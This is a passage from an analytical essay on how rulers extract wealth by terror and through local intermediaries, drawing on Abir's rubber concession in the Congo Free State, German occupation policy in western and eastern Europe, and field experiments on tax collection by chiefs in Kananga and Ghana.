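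All this cost Abir very little. It paid a sentry goods worth roughly 36 francs a year and made the villagers feed him. A post with 90 to 180 sentries spent between 3,300 and 6,600 francs a year on their wages, which it could cover by selling 330 to 660 kilograms of rubber at the late-1890s price of up to 10 francs a kilogram. The average post collected about 19 tons in 1903, so sentries' wages took only 2 or 3 per cent of its output.

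The state denied that the burden was heavy. Its reply to the British government, printed in Casement's *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma* (1904), put the tax at no more than forty hours' work a month. But around Baringa, in Abir's territory, men spent about ten days out of every fourteen in the forest looking for rubber. Spread over those days, forty hours a month would have been less than two hours' work a day.

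The quota was also far above what people delivered. If the 47,000 collectors on Abir's books in 1906 had each brought in 4 kilograms a fortnight, the company would have received nearly 4,900 tons a year, about five times what it collected in 1903. Many men must often have fallen short, so punishment was routine.

### Chiefs who refused

Even this system needed intermediaries. The companies held village chiefs responsible for the quota, and in July 1902 one post had 44 of them in prison. The companies killed chiefs who refused to cooperate and replaced them with outsiders who would enforce the quota. Chiefs were also responsible for the rubber owed by anyone who moved away, which gave them a reason to stop people leaving.

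One sentry in each village became its *kapita*, or head sentry, and recruited eight to ten bodyguards. According to Lowes and Montero, he then humiliated the heads of the local lineages, for example by making them carry rubbish alongside slaves. Some sentries took over settling disputes from the headmen. In Lingala, a language of the region, *kapita* is now a word for "chief".

Lugard wanted emirs whose people already obeyed them, and Mamdani's despots began with at least some local authority, but the kapita had only his gun. Lowes and Montero quote the historians Jean Stengers and Jan Vansina, who wrote that such chiefs "did not need to have any traditional legitimacy". These men supplied information and constant supervision, which a European agent overseeing dozens of villages could not provide himself. But a kapita could keep order only while the company had enough armed men to support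 him.

### An army that could turn on its officers

If the sentries met serious resistance, they could call on the Force Publique, the state's army. It grew from 200 men in 1886 to 3,186 in 1891 and 19,026 in 1898 (Draper 2023, *The Force Publique and Frontier Warfare in the Late 19th Century Congo*). The army began with mercenaries from elsewhere in Africa and later conscripted most of its men in the Congo. A paper for the Belgian Chamber of Representatives grouped taxes in kind with military levies as ways of making the population share the state's burdens. Soldiers also collected taxes and forced people to work (1914-1918-online 2017, *Force Publique*).

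A classroom handout, also called *Force Publique*, puts the army's share of the state budget at half. The handout is weak evidence for an important figure, but if the figure is roughly right for 1900, the army cost about five times what the state received from Abir that year. Abir's enforcement looked cheap partly because the state paid for the army behind it.

The army had only about 350 white officers and sergeants at any one time, or one for every 54 soldiers at its 1898 size. In 1895 the garrison at Luluabourg mutinied and seized at least 25,000 cartridges. Two years later a column of 3,000 men under Baron Dhanis mutinied on its way to the Nile, close to starvation after marching through forest for more than 100 days. The mutineers had access to 3,000 rifles and over 300,000 cartridges. The last of them surrendered in 1901, after more than 25 engagements that killed 20 Europeans and thousands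 of Africans.

These mutinies support the argument that a ruler who governs by terror depends on his enforcers, but hunger seems to explain the 1897 mutiny better than any change of opinion about Leopold's right to rule. The state survived because other soldiers kept fighting for it and because the mutineers split into separate groups and ran short of supplies. Draper notes that chiefs who hoped to gain from working with the state often lent it thousands of men.

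### Boom and collapse

In 1897 Abir spent 1.35 francs on each kilogram of rubber, including transport and duty, and could sell it in Europe for up to 10 francs. It made a profit of about 131,000 francs over its first two years, and almost 2.5 million in 1898 alone.

| Year | Rubber collected by Abir |
|---|---|
| 1895 | 70 tons |
| 1898 | 410 tons |
| 1903 | 951 tons |
| 1904 | about half the 1903 total |

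The quota explains much of the fall. A man could tap a vine and wait, or he could cut it up and squeeze out the sap, which was faster but killed it. Many men chose the faster method because hostages were being held at the post. Others destroyed vines on purpose, hoping the company would leave once the rubber had gone. Within 18 months of the post at Basankusu opening, no vines remained within 10 kilometres of it.

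As the vines grew scarcer, men had to go further for the same quota, and the company punished more of them for falling short. People fled or fought back. In the first half of 1905 they killed or wounded 142 Abir sentries. At Baringa, villagers cut off the post's food, and the post collected no rubber in 1905–06, even after state troops came to threaten the villagers. Abir gave up control of its territory in September 1906.

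Flight was a problem outside Abir's area too. Lord Cromer, Britain's chief representative in Egypt, travelled up the Nile in January 1903 and saw numerous villages on the British side but none on Leopold's. He blamed plundering by Leopold's soldiers and called the state's commercial principles "somewhat short-sighted". Cromer was comparing a rival with his own government, and he saw the country only from the river, but officers at two of Leopold's stations confirmed that the nearest villages were some way inland.

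### Did reformers end the rubber system?

Foreign critics usually get the credit for ending Leopold's rule. Roger Casement, the British consul, published his report on the atrocities in 1904, and the journalist E. D. Morel led a campaign against the state through the Congo Reform Association. Leopold had to send a commission of inquiry, whose report in 1905 confirmed systematic abuses. Belgium took over the colony in 1908.

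Harms argues that the reforms had little effect in Abir's territory, and that by 1906 the system had already broken down because the rubber had run out and the company had lost control. The dates support him, since Abir's output halved in 1904 and the commission reached Abir's territory only that December. Harms's detailed evidence comes from one company, but he finds a similar pattern in the production figures of others.

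In *After Red Rubber*, Van Oost and Henriet reach a similar conclusion about the years after annexation. They studied Aruwimi, a district near the Abir and Anversoise concessions, where the rubber tax yielded about 184 tons in 1907 and less than 13 tons in 1911. In 1910 a district commissioner was still leading troops against villages that refused to collect rubber, and the troops reportedly killed 167 people. The Belgian government abolished the tax there in stages, finishing in 1912, when almost no wild rubber was left.

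But the exhaustion of the vines does not explain why Leopold gave up the colony. In 1906 he told Abir's shareholders that he expected exports to return to normal within two years. He may have been reassuring investors, but he was not acting as if he thought the business was finished. The international outcry seems to have forced him out, as Van Oost and Henriet conclude, although the timing of the end of forced rubber collection depended largely on the supply of vines.

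### Why the death toll is disputed

Lowes and Montero repeat an estimate that 10 million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. Other estimates of the fall in population are as low as 1.2 million. Nobody had counted the whole population before Leopold's rule, so every total depends on a guess about how many people lived there.

Historians also disagree about which deaths to attribute to Leopold's rule. Smallpox and sleeping sickness spread through the region in these years and might have killed many people under any government. But men who were away collecting rubber could not clear new fields, sentries took crops and animals, and hungry people were more vulnerable to disease. Births fell and some people fled abroad, which lowered the population without adding to the deaths. The period from 1880 to 1920 also includes years before and after his rule. Even by the low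 estimates this was a disaster, and it also deprived the companies of labour, which was almost all that rubber collecting required.

### The old borders a century later

Lowes and Montero measured the lasting damage by comparing households within 100 kilometres of the concession borders, on either side, using health surveys from 2007 and 2014. Officials had drawn the borders along river basins when Europeans knew little of the interior, so villages just either side should have been similar before the concessions. The available evidence on climate, soil and earlier population supports this, although records of local customs cover only some of the ethnic groups.

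| Outcome | Just inside the old concessions, compared with just outside |
|---|---|
| Schooling | 1.4 fewer years, where the average is 5.1 |
| Household wealth | About 26% lower |
| Height for age, women and children | About 9 percentile points lower |

River basins might differ for reasons unrelated to rubber, so Lowes and Montero ran the same comparison on other major basins in the country, and most showed smaller gaps. They could not measure how many people moved across the borders during the rubber years, but only very selective migration could explain the whole result. Villages outside the concessions also suffered under colonial rule, so the comparison probably understates the total harm.

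They then interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town near the Anversoise border, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs inside the old concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected than those outside (34 in an earlier version, Lowes and Montero 2020), and did less to maintain roads and schools or settle disputes. Before the concessions, nearly all the recorded groups on both sides had hereditary headmen, so the gap may have arisen because villages outside later adopted elections while those inside did not.

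Lowes and Montero had expected people from the concessions to trust others less, but these people reported more trust, though the result is statistically clear only in the wider sample. They also felt closer to other people and believed more in sharing income, and these effects were stronger. In one experiment, participants decided how much of a stranger's earnings to take, and those from the concessions took about 5 percentage points more. Lowes and Montero interpret this as support for sharing, though participants gained from what they took. They suggest that villagers learned to rely on one another because their chiefs could not protect them. If so, villagers could still cooperate even though terror had weakened their leaders.

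### Why nobody saved the vines

From 1896 the state required Abir to plant 150 rubber trees or vines for every ton of rubber it exported, and in 1902 the state raised the number to 500. Some of the plantations existed only on paper. Agents usually stayed at a post for two years, but one kind of vine they had to plant gave no rubber for its first eight years. An agent who moved workers from collecting rubber to tending young plants would have lowered his own commission and raised his successor's.

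Abir had a 30-year lease, so it had more reason to wait. By the same arithmetic as Levi's time horizons, a firm with a 5% chance each year of losing its concession would value a franc due in eight years at no more than 66 centimes, and a firm with a 20% chance would value it at no more than 17 centimes. But Abir paid its agents for the current year's rubber, so their time horizon mattered more than the company's.

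Leopold himself may have lost little by stripping the forest. A vine planted in 1902 that took eight years to mature would have produced its first rubber in 1910, around the time plantations in Southeast Asia began to drive down the price. He could not have known this for certain, but high prices gave him a reason to sell quickly.

Terror was profitable for about a decade because the forest already held rubber that had taken years to grow. Few empires had such a stock to use up. If a ruler had used the same methods on peasants who paid a yearly grain tax, revenue would have begun to fall after the first harvest.

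## How much can an occupier extract from people who hate it? Nazi-occupied Europe

By the end of 1942 Nazi Germany controlled most of continental Europe. It had more to take than Leopold's companies did, because an industrial country can keep producing for an occupier as long as its people go to work. It also needed a great deal, because the army was calling up German workers. Germany's civilian workforce shrank from 39 million in 1939 to 29 million in 1944, according to the economic historian Hein Klemann's *Exploitation and destruction in Nazi-occupied Europe* (2020).

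Few people in occupied Europe thought Germany had any right to govern them. Even in Denmark, where the occupation was mildest, the local Nazi party won only 1.8 per cent of the vote in 1939 and 2.1 per cent in 1943, according to the German-language study *Dänemark*. In western Europe, Germany mostly kept existing officials, police and firms working under its instructions. In Poland and the occupied Soviet Union, it destroyed the state and murdered much of the educated class.

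### A few Germans and many local officials

Denmark kept its king, parliament, cabinet and courts until August 1943. Germany never set up a formal occupation authority there, according to a trial transcript published by the Harvard Law School Nuremberg Trials Project. In Belgium and the Netherlands, the ministers fled to London and senior civil servants ran the ministries under German supervision. France signed an armistice in June 1940. German troops occupied the north and the Atlantic coast, while a French government under Marshal Philippe Pétain moved to Vichy, in the unoccupied south. The Vichy government's laws also applied in the occupied zone if the Germans approved them.

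In 1941 Werner Best, an SS lawyer on the staff of the German military command in Paris, compared the ways Germany governed occupied countries. He favoured what he called supervisory administration, in which a small German staff directed senior local officials and left the daily work to the local bureaucracy. In late 1942 he became Germany's chief representative in Denmark.

The Wilson Quarterly (2008) puts the number of German administrators in France at fewer than 40,000 until 1943, many of them too old or unfit for the front. That is about one for every thousand inhabitants. British India had one British soldier or policeman for every 5,000 or 6,000 people, so Germany watched the French more closely, though with men it could easily spare. The German army also had many more troops in France, mainly to guard the coast against an Allied landing, but they would also have discouraged anyone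 planning a revolt.

### Serving France by obeying Germany

Officials had reasons to stay at their posts that had nothing to do with liking Germany. In 1937–38 the Dutch government had adopted guidelines for an enemy occupation, as *Initial choices and conditions* recounts. Civil servants were to carry on for the sake of the population, unless their work would help the enemy more than the population. In France the armistice required the government to tell its officials in the occupied zone to cooperate with the German military. A French policeman could therefore do what the Germans wanted while taking orders only from his own superiors. Those superiors appeared to serve a lawful government, because parliament had voted Pétain full powers in July 1940.

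Some of these officials also worked against Germany. French counter-intelligence arrested about 2,000 German spies between 1940 and 1942, and several dozen were executed, according to a review of Simon Kitson's research in Reviews in History. Vichy was supplying Germany with goods on a vast scale in those years. The counter-intelligence officers evidently saw themselves as defending a French state that still had secrets and borders to protect.

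Patriotism could lead people to collaborate as well as to resist. In *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018) use France to challenge the common view that nationalists fight foreign occupiers. The Vichy government collaborated even though France could have fought on in 1940, for example from North Africa. They argue that political leaders connect nationalism to other goals, so it can support opposite policies. In France, domestic rivalries and Germany's apparent victory in 1940 kept nationalism from turning into general resistance. Many on the right blamed the left for the defeat and saw a chance to remake the country without it.

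In 1941 Vichy's leaders expected Britain to give in soon and wanted a good place for France in a Europe under German control. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* reports that they handed over far more money and manpower than the armistice required. They misjudged the war, but they reasoned much like Przeworski's minister, who stays loyal because he expects everyone else to.

France is only one case, and the result there depended on what Germany offered. Poles were no less nationalistic than the French, but Germany never offered them a state of their own to run.

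### How France paid for its own occupation

The armistice obliged France to pay the costs of the German army on its soil. Germany set these at 400 million francs a day, far more than the army cost. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) describes how the Banque de France, the central bank, credited the money to a German account, which German buyers used to pay French firms for goods. Germany had also fixed an exchange rate that overvalued its currency by about half, which made French goods cheap for soldiers and other German buyers.

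A French treasury inspector later remarked that the Germans always paid properly, but "with the money that they stole from us". A manufacturer who filled a German order lost nothing and might profit. The whole country bore the cost through taxes, debt and higher prices.

| Year | Payments, billion francs | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
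| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

The percentages are somewhat too high because official GDP left out a large black market, but the payments do not include what the Germans seized. After allowing for inflation, Occhino and colleagues put the total payments at 111 per cent of France's 1939 GDP. The main part of the reparations imposed on Germany after the First World War came to 83 per cent of one year's GDP, and Germany defaulted. In the published version of their study, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly, they conclude that France probably paid the most possible "when a state is left intact".

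The way Vichy raised the money gives a rough idea of how far people trusted it:

| How France covered the cost | First World War | 1940–44 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 4% | 30% |
| Borrowing | 83% | 36% |
| New money | 13% | 34% |

In the First World War, French people lent money to a government that was defending them. Vichy controlled the financial markets to push savings into its bonds, and still had to print a third of what it needed. Part of the difference is that France could borrow abroad in the first war but not in the second. Even so, the payments to the occupier did not depend on public approval. A central bank can create money for an occupier without asking the public, which then faces shortages and rising prices.

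The great majority of businesses adapted to this system, each for its own mixture of reasons. Lemmes (2008) found in *Collaboration in wartime France, 1940–1944* that real enthusiasm for economic collaboration was as rare as real resistance. At first, businesses could make money from it. German orders helped bring western Europe to full employment in 1941, for the first time since 1929. Scherner and White note in *Paying for Hitler's War* that Danish companies earned good profits and kept quiet about them after the war.

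### What the other western countries gave

Klemann estimates that occupied western Europe contributed 75.6 billion Reichsmarks to the German war effort by the end of 1944, or 1,170 marks per person. The Dutch contributed 1,667 marks each and the Norwegians 2,379, but the French only 955. Liberman ranks the countries in a similar order. He finds that France supplied about half of what Germany took from western Europe, but that Germany extracted at higher rates from the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway.

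Norway's figure includes money spent on feeding and housing the German army there and building its fortifications, which did little for the war elsewhere. Germany kept several hundred thousand troops in this country of about 3 million people because Hitler feared a British landing.

Klemann attributes France's low figure to shortages rather than sabotage. French output of coal and raw materials fell, and German officials would not send supplies that their own factories needed. Liberman also blamed shortages for the decline of the occupied economies. If they are right, German policy held back French production more than French hostility did, as Liberman's theory of conquest would predict.

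France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, according to estimates that Scherner and White cite from Klemann and Sergei Kudryashov and from the historian Mark Mazower. Mazower also estimates that half the French workforce was working for the German war effort by 1943. Denmark, which kept its own government longest, delivered only about a tenth of its production.

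Klemann calculates that all the occupied countries together covered 28.6 per cent of Germany's war costs, if booty and forced labour are included. Scherner and White put the share at between a quarter and a third. Klemann dismisses the historian Götz Aly's figure of 70 per cent.

Klemann calls even his own result a failure. The western economies together were 86 per cent as large as Germany's before the war, so contributing at the German rate, they alone should have covered around 40 per cent of the cost. This is a demanding test, because it compares conquered people with Germans paying for their own country's war. More than a quarter of the cost of a world war was a very large gain for an occupier with so little support.

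### Plunder and starvation in the east

Germany had different aims in the east. In Poland it closed the universities and shot or imprisoned priests, teachers and officers. In May 1941, seven weeks before the invasion of the Soviet Union, senior German officials agreed on what historians call the Hunger Plan. Priemel, in *Occupying Ukraine*, explains the reasoning of the plan's main author, the agriculture official Herbert Backe. Ukraine grew a surplus of food, but northern and central Russia consumed it. If Germany cut those regions off, several million tons would become available for Germany and western Europe. The planners accepted that "tens of millions" of people would die.

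The plan was never carried out in full, but the occupation killed people on a vast scale. Set beside the contributions, Klemann's figures for civilian deaths run in the opposite direction:

| Region | Contribution per head, Reichsmarks | Civilian deaths, share of pre-war population |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 1,170 | 1.0% |
| Czech lands | 560 | 2.2% |
| Balkans | 420 | 3.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 90 | 8.7% |

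The deaths include murdered Jews. The Czech death rate is for all of Czechoslovakia. Klemann prints a contribution of 1,019 marks for the Czech lands, but his totals give 560. The eastern death rate covers about twice as many people as the eastern contribution, presumably because it includes Soviet territory that Germany never held, so the death rate under German rule was probably higher still.

The east's poverty explains only part of the gap. Western Europe had about twice the income per head but gave thirteen times as much, or six times as much in proportion to pre-war output. These figures leave out booty and forced labour, worth another 24.6 billion marks, and the east supplied much of both. Even if all of that had come from the east, the region would still have yielded less for its size than the west. However, Germany also held most of the Soviet territory for a shorter time.

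Klemann thinks Germany's treatment of people depended on more than racism. The Czechs were Slavs, but Germany wanted their coal, steel and machinery, so it gave them higher official rations than anyone else in occupied Europe. It also used terror on them. After Czechoslovak agents killed the German governor, Reinhard Heydrich, in 1942, the Germans shot the men of Lidice and razed the village, while Czech factories kept working. Further east, the front moved back and forth, and the armies took or destroyed whatever they found.

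### When obedience stops being safe

German policy in the east also removed much of the reason to obey, because anyone who kept to the rules risked starving. People whose work was of no use to Germany received no rations. Klemann infers from the number who survived that they grew and traded a great deal of food illegally.

The earlier rule of thumb for obedience assumed that people who obeyed were safe. Suppose instead that someone who disobeys has a chance *p* of punishment, while someone who obeys has a chance *q* of suffering the same fate anyway. People who feel no duty to the ruler will then obey only if

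(*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ *t*

If a demand is worth 10 and the penalty for refusing it is 200, a 20 per cent chance of punishment is more than enough to make villagers obey, provided the obedient are left alone, because the expected penalty is 40. But if reprisals, hunger and labour round-ups give obedient villagers a 16 per cent chance of the same fate, disobeying adds only 4 percentage points to their risk. That raises their expected penalty by 8, which is less than the 10 they keep by refusing, so they do better to disobey. If the two risks are equal, no penalty, however large, makes obedience the better choice.

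Many villagers in Belarus and northern Ukraine were in a similar position. Germans burned villages they suspected of feeding partisans, and partisans punished villages that fed the Germans. Joining an armed band in the forest could be the safer choice, especially for a young man the Germans might otherwise send to Germany. By 1943 partisans controlled large parts of the Belarusian countryside. The Wilson Center's *Occupied Economies*, a summary of Klemann and Kudryashov's research, traces the partisan war and the collapse of society in the east to German plunder.

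Even in occupied Soviet territory, the Germans could not manage without local help. They relied on village elders to deliver grain and on large numbers of locally recruited police. They also kept most collective farms, because it was easier to collect a harvest from one farm than from a hundred households. But the Germans offered the elders and policemen much less than they offered a French prefect, and many of the policemen deserted when the war turned against Germany.

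*Europe Under Occupation* concludes that Germany gained less from the occupied Soviet Union than from France, which was much smaller, and that it had bought more Soviet farm produce and other goods before the invasion than it took afterwards. Some German officials, including the finance minister, Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk, had doubted beforehand that the conquest would be profitable.

The best argument on the other side comes from Priemel, who thinks that without Ukrainian raw materials the German war machine would probably have ground to a halt well before 1945. Before the war, Ukraine produced more than a third of the Soviet Union's manganese, which steelmakers need, and most of its iron ore. A total in marks does not show how hard such a material would have been to replace. Terror could therefore still secure a few vital goods, mainly from mines, which were fixed in place, but it was much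 worse at getting food and work from millions of scattered villagers.

### The labour draft of 1943

In the west, Germany's demand for labour weakened the arrangement more than anything else did. Germany still held about a million French prisoners of war. In 1942 it offered to release one for every three skilled workers who volunteered for its factories, but too few came forward. Vichy then made labour service compulsory, and in February 1943 it called up whole age groups of young men. In all, about a tenth of the French labour force went to work in Germany, according to The Wilson Quarterly.

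Most people could put up with higher prices, but obeying the new draft law meant sending a son away, possibly to a city under Allied bombing. In the invented province, a household that owed a tax of 10 and felt a duty worth 6 paid if the ruler checked 10 per cent of households. If losing a son is as bad for the household as a tax of 30, and the penalty is still 40, the ruler must check 60 per cent. If people also stop believing that their officials are protecting them, and so feel no duty to obey, he must check 75 per cent.

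Klemann reports that for each western European the Germans drafted for labor, two others went into hiding. Some of the Frenchmen in hiding joined armed groups in the hills, and many more found work on farms. The draft was a bad trade even for Germany, because the local economy lost three workers for each one Germany gained. If between a third and a half of what those three produced had been going to Germany, then Germany gave up the output of one to one and a half workers to get one. The loss was probably smaller than this, since people in hiding often kept working, but so was the gain, because the recruits were unwilling.

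In September 1943 Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, agreed with the French production minister to exempt workers in French factories that produced for Germany from forced labour in Germany. Other Nazi leaders kept pressing for more forced labour.

The war was also turning against Germany, which lost an army at Stalingrad in early 1943, and French officials now had to consider what an Allied victory would mean for them. In Denmark, strikes and sabotage spread that summer. The Germans demanded the death penalty for saboteurs, the Danish government refused and stopped governing, and the German army took direct control on 29 August. When the Germans tried to round up Denmark's Jews that October, Danes helped more than 7,000 escape by boat to Sweden. In July 1942, by contrast, French police had arrested nearly 13,000 Jews in and around Paris on Germany's behalf. Rescue was far easier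 in Denmark because neutral Sweden was only a few miles away, but the Danish police had also stopped believing that cooperation protected anyone.

Even so, officials and firms could lose faith in an arrangement and still keep to it, at least while German troops were nearby. Danish civil servants kept running their ministries without a government. French payments peaked in 1943, the year of the labour draft, when support for Vichy was falling fast. But money was easier to collect than labour. The Banque de France needed only a few clerks to credit an account, whereas the draft needed mayors and policemen in every district to find young men whom their neighbours were hiding.

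### Borrowed legitimacy and outside rescue

The occupation of western Europe supports Liberman's main point. Germany took a third or more of France's recorded output for three years running, even though most French people wanted it to lose the war. Germany would have gained little more by making the occupation popular, at least while there was coal to keep the factories running.

The occupation is weaker evidence that fear alone was enough. Germany ruled France through a government that many French people at first thought was their own, and White, in *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, attributes the flow of resources to the French elite's collaboration as well as most people's passivity. Germany relied on that government's legitimacy, much as Lugard had relied on the emirs'. People still felt the duty *m* in the formula, but they felt it toward Pétain, the Danish king or a Dutch mayor, and it weakened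 with every unpopular order these men passed on.

Nobody can tell how much obedience would have been left after twenty years of occupation. Vichy had lost a good deal of it within three, largely because people expected the Allies to win. That hope gave officials a reason to keep their distance from the Germans, and everyone else a reason to wait for the Allied armies instead of risking their lives. Without it, more people might have resigned themselves to German rule, or more might have fought.

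The economic evidence is also mixed. Dutch industry had more capacity in 1945 than in 1940, and Klemann estimates that total output fell by only 14 per cent, so Germany had not used up the country's productive capacity as Abir had used up its vines. In France, legal economic activity fell by about half. Occhino and colleagues calculate that France's payments to Germany were equivalent to a 16 per cent cut in French consumption for twenty years.

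No western population drove the Germans out by itself. Allied armies freed France and Belgium in 1944. Germany still occupied Denmark, most of Norway and the western Netherlands in May 1945, and its garrisons left only because it had surrendered.

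## What do local collaborators supply? Experiments and village records

Pétain's government gave the Germans officials who knew France and an authority that many French people at first accepted. Intermediaries in earlier empires often supplied both local knowledge and accepted authority, so it is hard to tell which one the ruler needed. The answer affects how long he needs them, because he can learn for himself who owns what, but that knowledge will not make villagers think he is their rightful chief. Three modern studies try to separate information from acceptance. Two of them come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where a weak government still has to choose between relying on chiefs and relying on officials, as earlier rulers did.

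### City chiefs and state agents in Kananga

Kananga, the capital of Kasaï-Central province, has more than a million people. Before 2018 the provincial government raised only about 30 US cents per person a year in tax. That year it worked with Balán, Bergeron and colleagues to test different kinds of property tax collector, in an experiment reported in *Local Elites as State Capacity* (2021). They randomly assigned 356 neighbourhoods, with about 45,000 properties, to several collection arrangements. Tax ministry agents went door to door in some neighbourhoods, and city chiefs did so in an equal number.

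Elders choose a city chief, usually a respected long-time resident, and the government confirms him. He settles disputes, especially over property, and organises neighbours to repair roads and bridges. The job has no regular salary. The chiefs who worked on the campaign had an average age of 59, compared with 31 for the agents.

Both groups followed the same rules. Working in pairs, the collectors registered every property, gave the owner a letter stating the tax and asked for payment. For the rest of the month, they returned to whichever houses they chose. Owners of mud-brick houses owed about $2 a year, and owners of cement houses about $9. Collectors earned a small fee for each house they registered and, on average, 30 per cent of the tax they brought in.

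When chiefs collected the tax, 9.5 per cent of owners paid, compared with 6.3 per cent when agents collected it, and revenue was 44 per cent higher. In a few neighbourhoods where owners had to take the money to the ministry themselves, 0.1 per cent paid.

The chiefs also seem to have taken more bribes. On three of four survey measures, the share of households reporting informal payments was between 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points higher under chiefs than under agents, and the fourth showed no difference. Owners paid nearly all the bribes to collectors instead of the tax. The most common bribe was a third of the tax on a mud-brick house, so owner and collector both gained at the government's expense. Balán and colleagues calculate that the government should still prefer chiefs unless it thinks a dollar of bribes does 15 times as much harm as a dollar of revenue does good. But the chiefs valued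 houses more accurately than the agents did, and more often gave elderly and disabled owners the exemptions the law allows.

### Giving the agents what the chief knew

In a third group of neighbourhoods, agents collected the tax but first spent half a day with the chief. He went through the register line by line, rated each owner's ability and willingness to pay on a three-point scale, and took no further part. The share of owners who paid was 2.2 percentage points higher than where agents had no advice, although one section of the paper gives 2.4. Advice alone therefore produced roughly 70 per cent of the gain from using chiefs as collectors.

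Knowing who would pay was valuable because collectors returned to only 43 per cent of households. Suppose 15 of a district's 100 households would pay if a collector returned, and he has time to revisit 40. If he picks at random, he can expect to find 6 of the 15. If a chief's advice leads him to 9, revenue rises by half, even though nobody has become more willing to pay.

Agents who had talked to a chief made no more visits than other agents, but they went to different houses and collected more often when they got there. Advice from chiefs who did well in a quiz about their neighbours raised the share of owners who paid by 2.8 percentage points more than advice from other chiefs. Even agents without advice did better near their own homes, and the share of owners who paid fell by 0.3 percentage points for each kilometre farther away.

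Balán and colleagues also tested whether chiefs were more persuasive. During registration, every collector had to go from house to house in order, so knowing whom to visit was no help, and chiefs collected no more than agents. The chiefs' advantage over agents was not clearly larger where residents trusted their chief more, or where the chiefs' tax letters threatened punishment by a senior local chief.

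This is good evidence that information explains most of the gain, but it does not rule out some effect of the chiefs' standing. Few people paid during registration, so a modest difference in persuasiveness would have been hard to detect. Chiefs also collected more than the agents they had advised. The chiefs may have known things they could not pass on in half a day, such as when a household was likely to have cash. Or people may have found it harder to refuse them.

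### Collectors who learned for themselves

An experiment in Ghana suggests that officials can acquire this knowledge without a chief. In the average Ghanaian district, only 27 per cent of properties have a number on a named street, so collectors often cannot find the people they are supposed to tax. For *Technology and Tax Capacity* (2022), Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues worked with 56 collectors in Madina, a fairly prosperous municipality. Half of them received a tablet that showed where each property was.

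Over six weeks the collectors with tablets delivered 27 per cent more bills than the others but collected 103 per cent more tax. The tablets held no information about who was likely to pay. According to Dzansi and colleagues, the collectors used the time they saved on finding houses to visit owners more often and talk to them for longer. Repeated surveys showed that they became better at judging who would pay, and they concentrated on households likely to pay. Bribes, if anything, increased as well.

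In Kananga, the ministry moved its agents to new neighbourhoods every month, so the experiment compared long-time residents with near-strangers. Agents who stayed for several years would probably have closed part of the gap. But an official who stays long enough to know the residents also has time to make private arrangements with them.

### Armed groups and village chiefs

The second Congolese study is about rule by armed groups, which often had little besides guns. Hundreds of these groups have governed villages in the east of the country since the 1990s. *On the Origins of Direct Rule* (Henn, Marchais and colleagues, 2024) uses the histories of 106 villages in North Kivu province, covering 249 episodes in which an armed group or the state's own forces controlled a village for at least a month. It records which tasks these rulers did themselves and which they left to the village chief.

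They also scored each chief's power based on his ancestry, whether he had gone through the proper enthronement ceremony, his charisma and his skill as a manager. The score also included spiritual powers, because many villagers expect a chief to protect them by supernatural means. More than half thought their chief could control the rain.

| Task | Episodes in which the chief did it | Did groups leave more of it to strong chiefs? |
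|---|---|---|
| Organising the head tax | 68% | No clear difference |
| Administering the village | 26% | Yes |
| Campaigning for the group | 25% | Yes, but the evidence is weaker |
| Judging disputes | 23% | Yes |
| Holding political power | 20% | On only one of two measures |
| Recruiting fighters | 16% | No clear difference |

The figures for tax, campaigning and justice refer to the first year of each episode. The campaigns were public meetings at which the chief explained the group's aims and defended its right to rule. Chiefs held them in 35 per cent of episodes involving foreign or foreign-backed groups, but in only 10 per cent of those involving local militias. Foreign groups also relied on chiefs for recruits far more often. They seem to have wanted the chiefs to help them gain the acceptance they lacked.

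Armed groups delegated more to chiefs who shared the villagers' ethnicity, and less to chiefs who shared the fighters' ethnicity. This fits the idea that a chief is most useful when villagers accept him more readily than they accept the ruler. But such a chief may also know more about the villagers, so ethnicity does not fully separate the effect of acceptance from the effect of information.

The longer a group stayed, the more it did for itself. It began to collect tolls and taxes on mills and markets, while the chief kept collecting the head tax. It also took over judging disputes, and the chief campaigned on its behalf less often. Henn and colleagues conclude that the groups needed the chiefs less once they had learned how to govern and the chiefs' early campaigns had helped make the groups acceptable.

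The learning part of this explanation is easier to accept than the part about legitimacy. A group may have stopped its campaigns because they had worked, or because villagers were by then too frightened or too used to the group for it to bother continuing them. The order of events fits both. The evidence for the later years also comes only from groups that held a village for that long.

All of this evidence relies on memory, because the researchers interviewed people in 2015 about events as far back as 1990. In each village they spent a week with five to ten well-informed residents, then questioned six randomly chosen households in private. They used floods, attacks and other local events to work out dates.

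People probably remember who collected a tax more accurately than how powerful a chief seemed 20 years ago. If the armed group had left the court to a chief, people might remember him as powerful for that reason. Henn and colleagues therefore made a second estimate of each chief's power from facts that are harder to misremember, such as whether he was related to the previous chief and owned the land by custom, and the results were much the same.

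### Foreign rulers in the laboratory

Horne, Hechter and their colleagues ran a laboratory test with American and Israeli students. The students complied less with alien rulers than with native ones, even when the alien rulers had the power to punish them.

The rule of thumb for obedience suggests why. Punishment adds the same *pF* for either ruler, so a native ruler to whom people also feel some duty *m* still gets more obedience. But a large enough penalty can make up for any lack of felt duty, and a university laboratory can impose only mild penalties. The experiment therefore shows that foreignness is a handicap, but it doesn't rule out that a brutal ruler could overcome it.

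Other experiments find that people respond to how a leader gained power. *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* reports on games in which 1,541 Ugandan farmers contributed more to a common fund under leaders they had elected than under leaders chosen by lottery. Blattman describes work in Liberian villages by the political scientist Rob Blair, who found that obedience depended on an authority's legitimacy and on how much contact people had had with it.

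Force can produce cooperation too. *Harsh but Expedient* reports an experiment with 288 adults in which groups cooperated more under leaders with a reputation for dominance, because members feared punishment. It made no difference whether the group had elected the leader or the experimenters had assigned him. This is consistent with Horne and colleagues, since punishment can make people obey a foreign ruler more but still less than they would obey a native one.

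### Why the studies point in different directions

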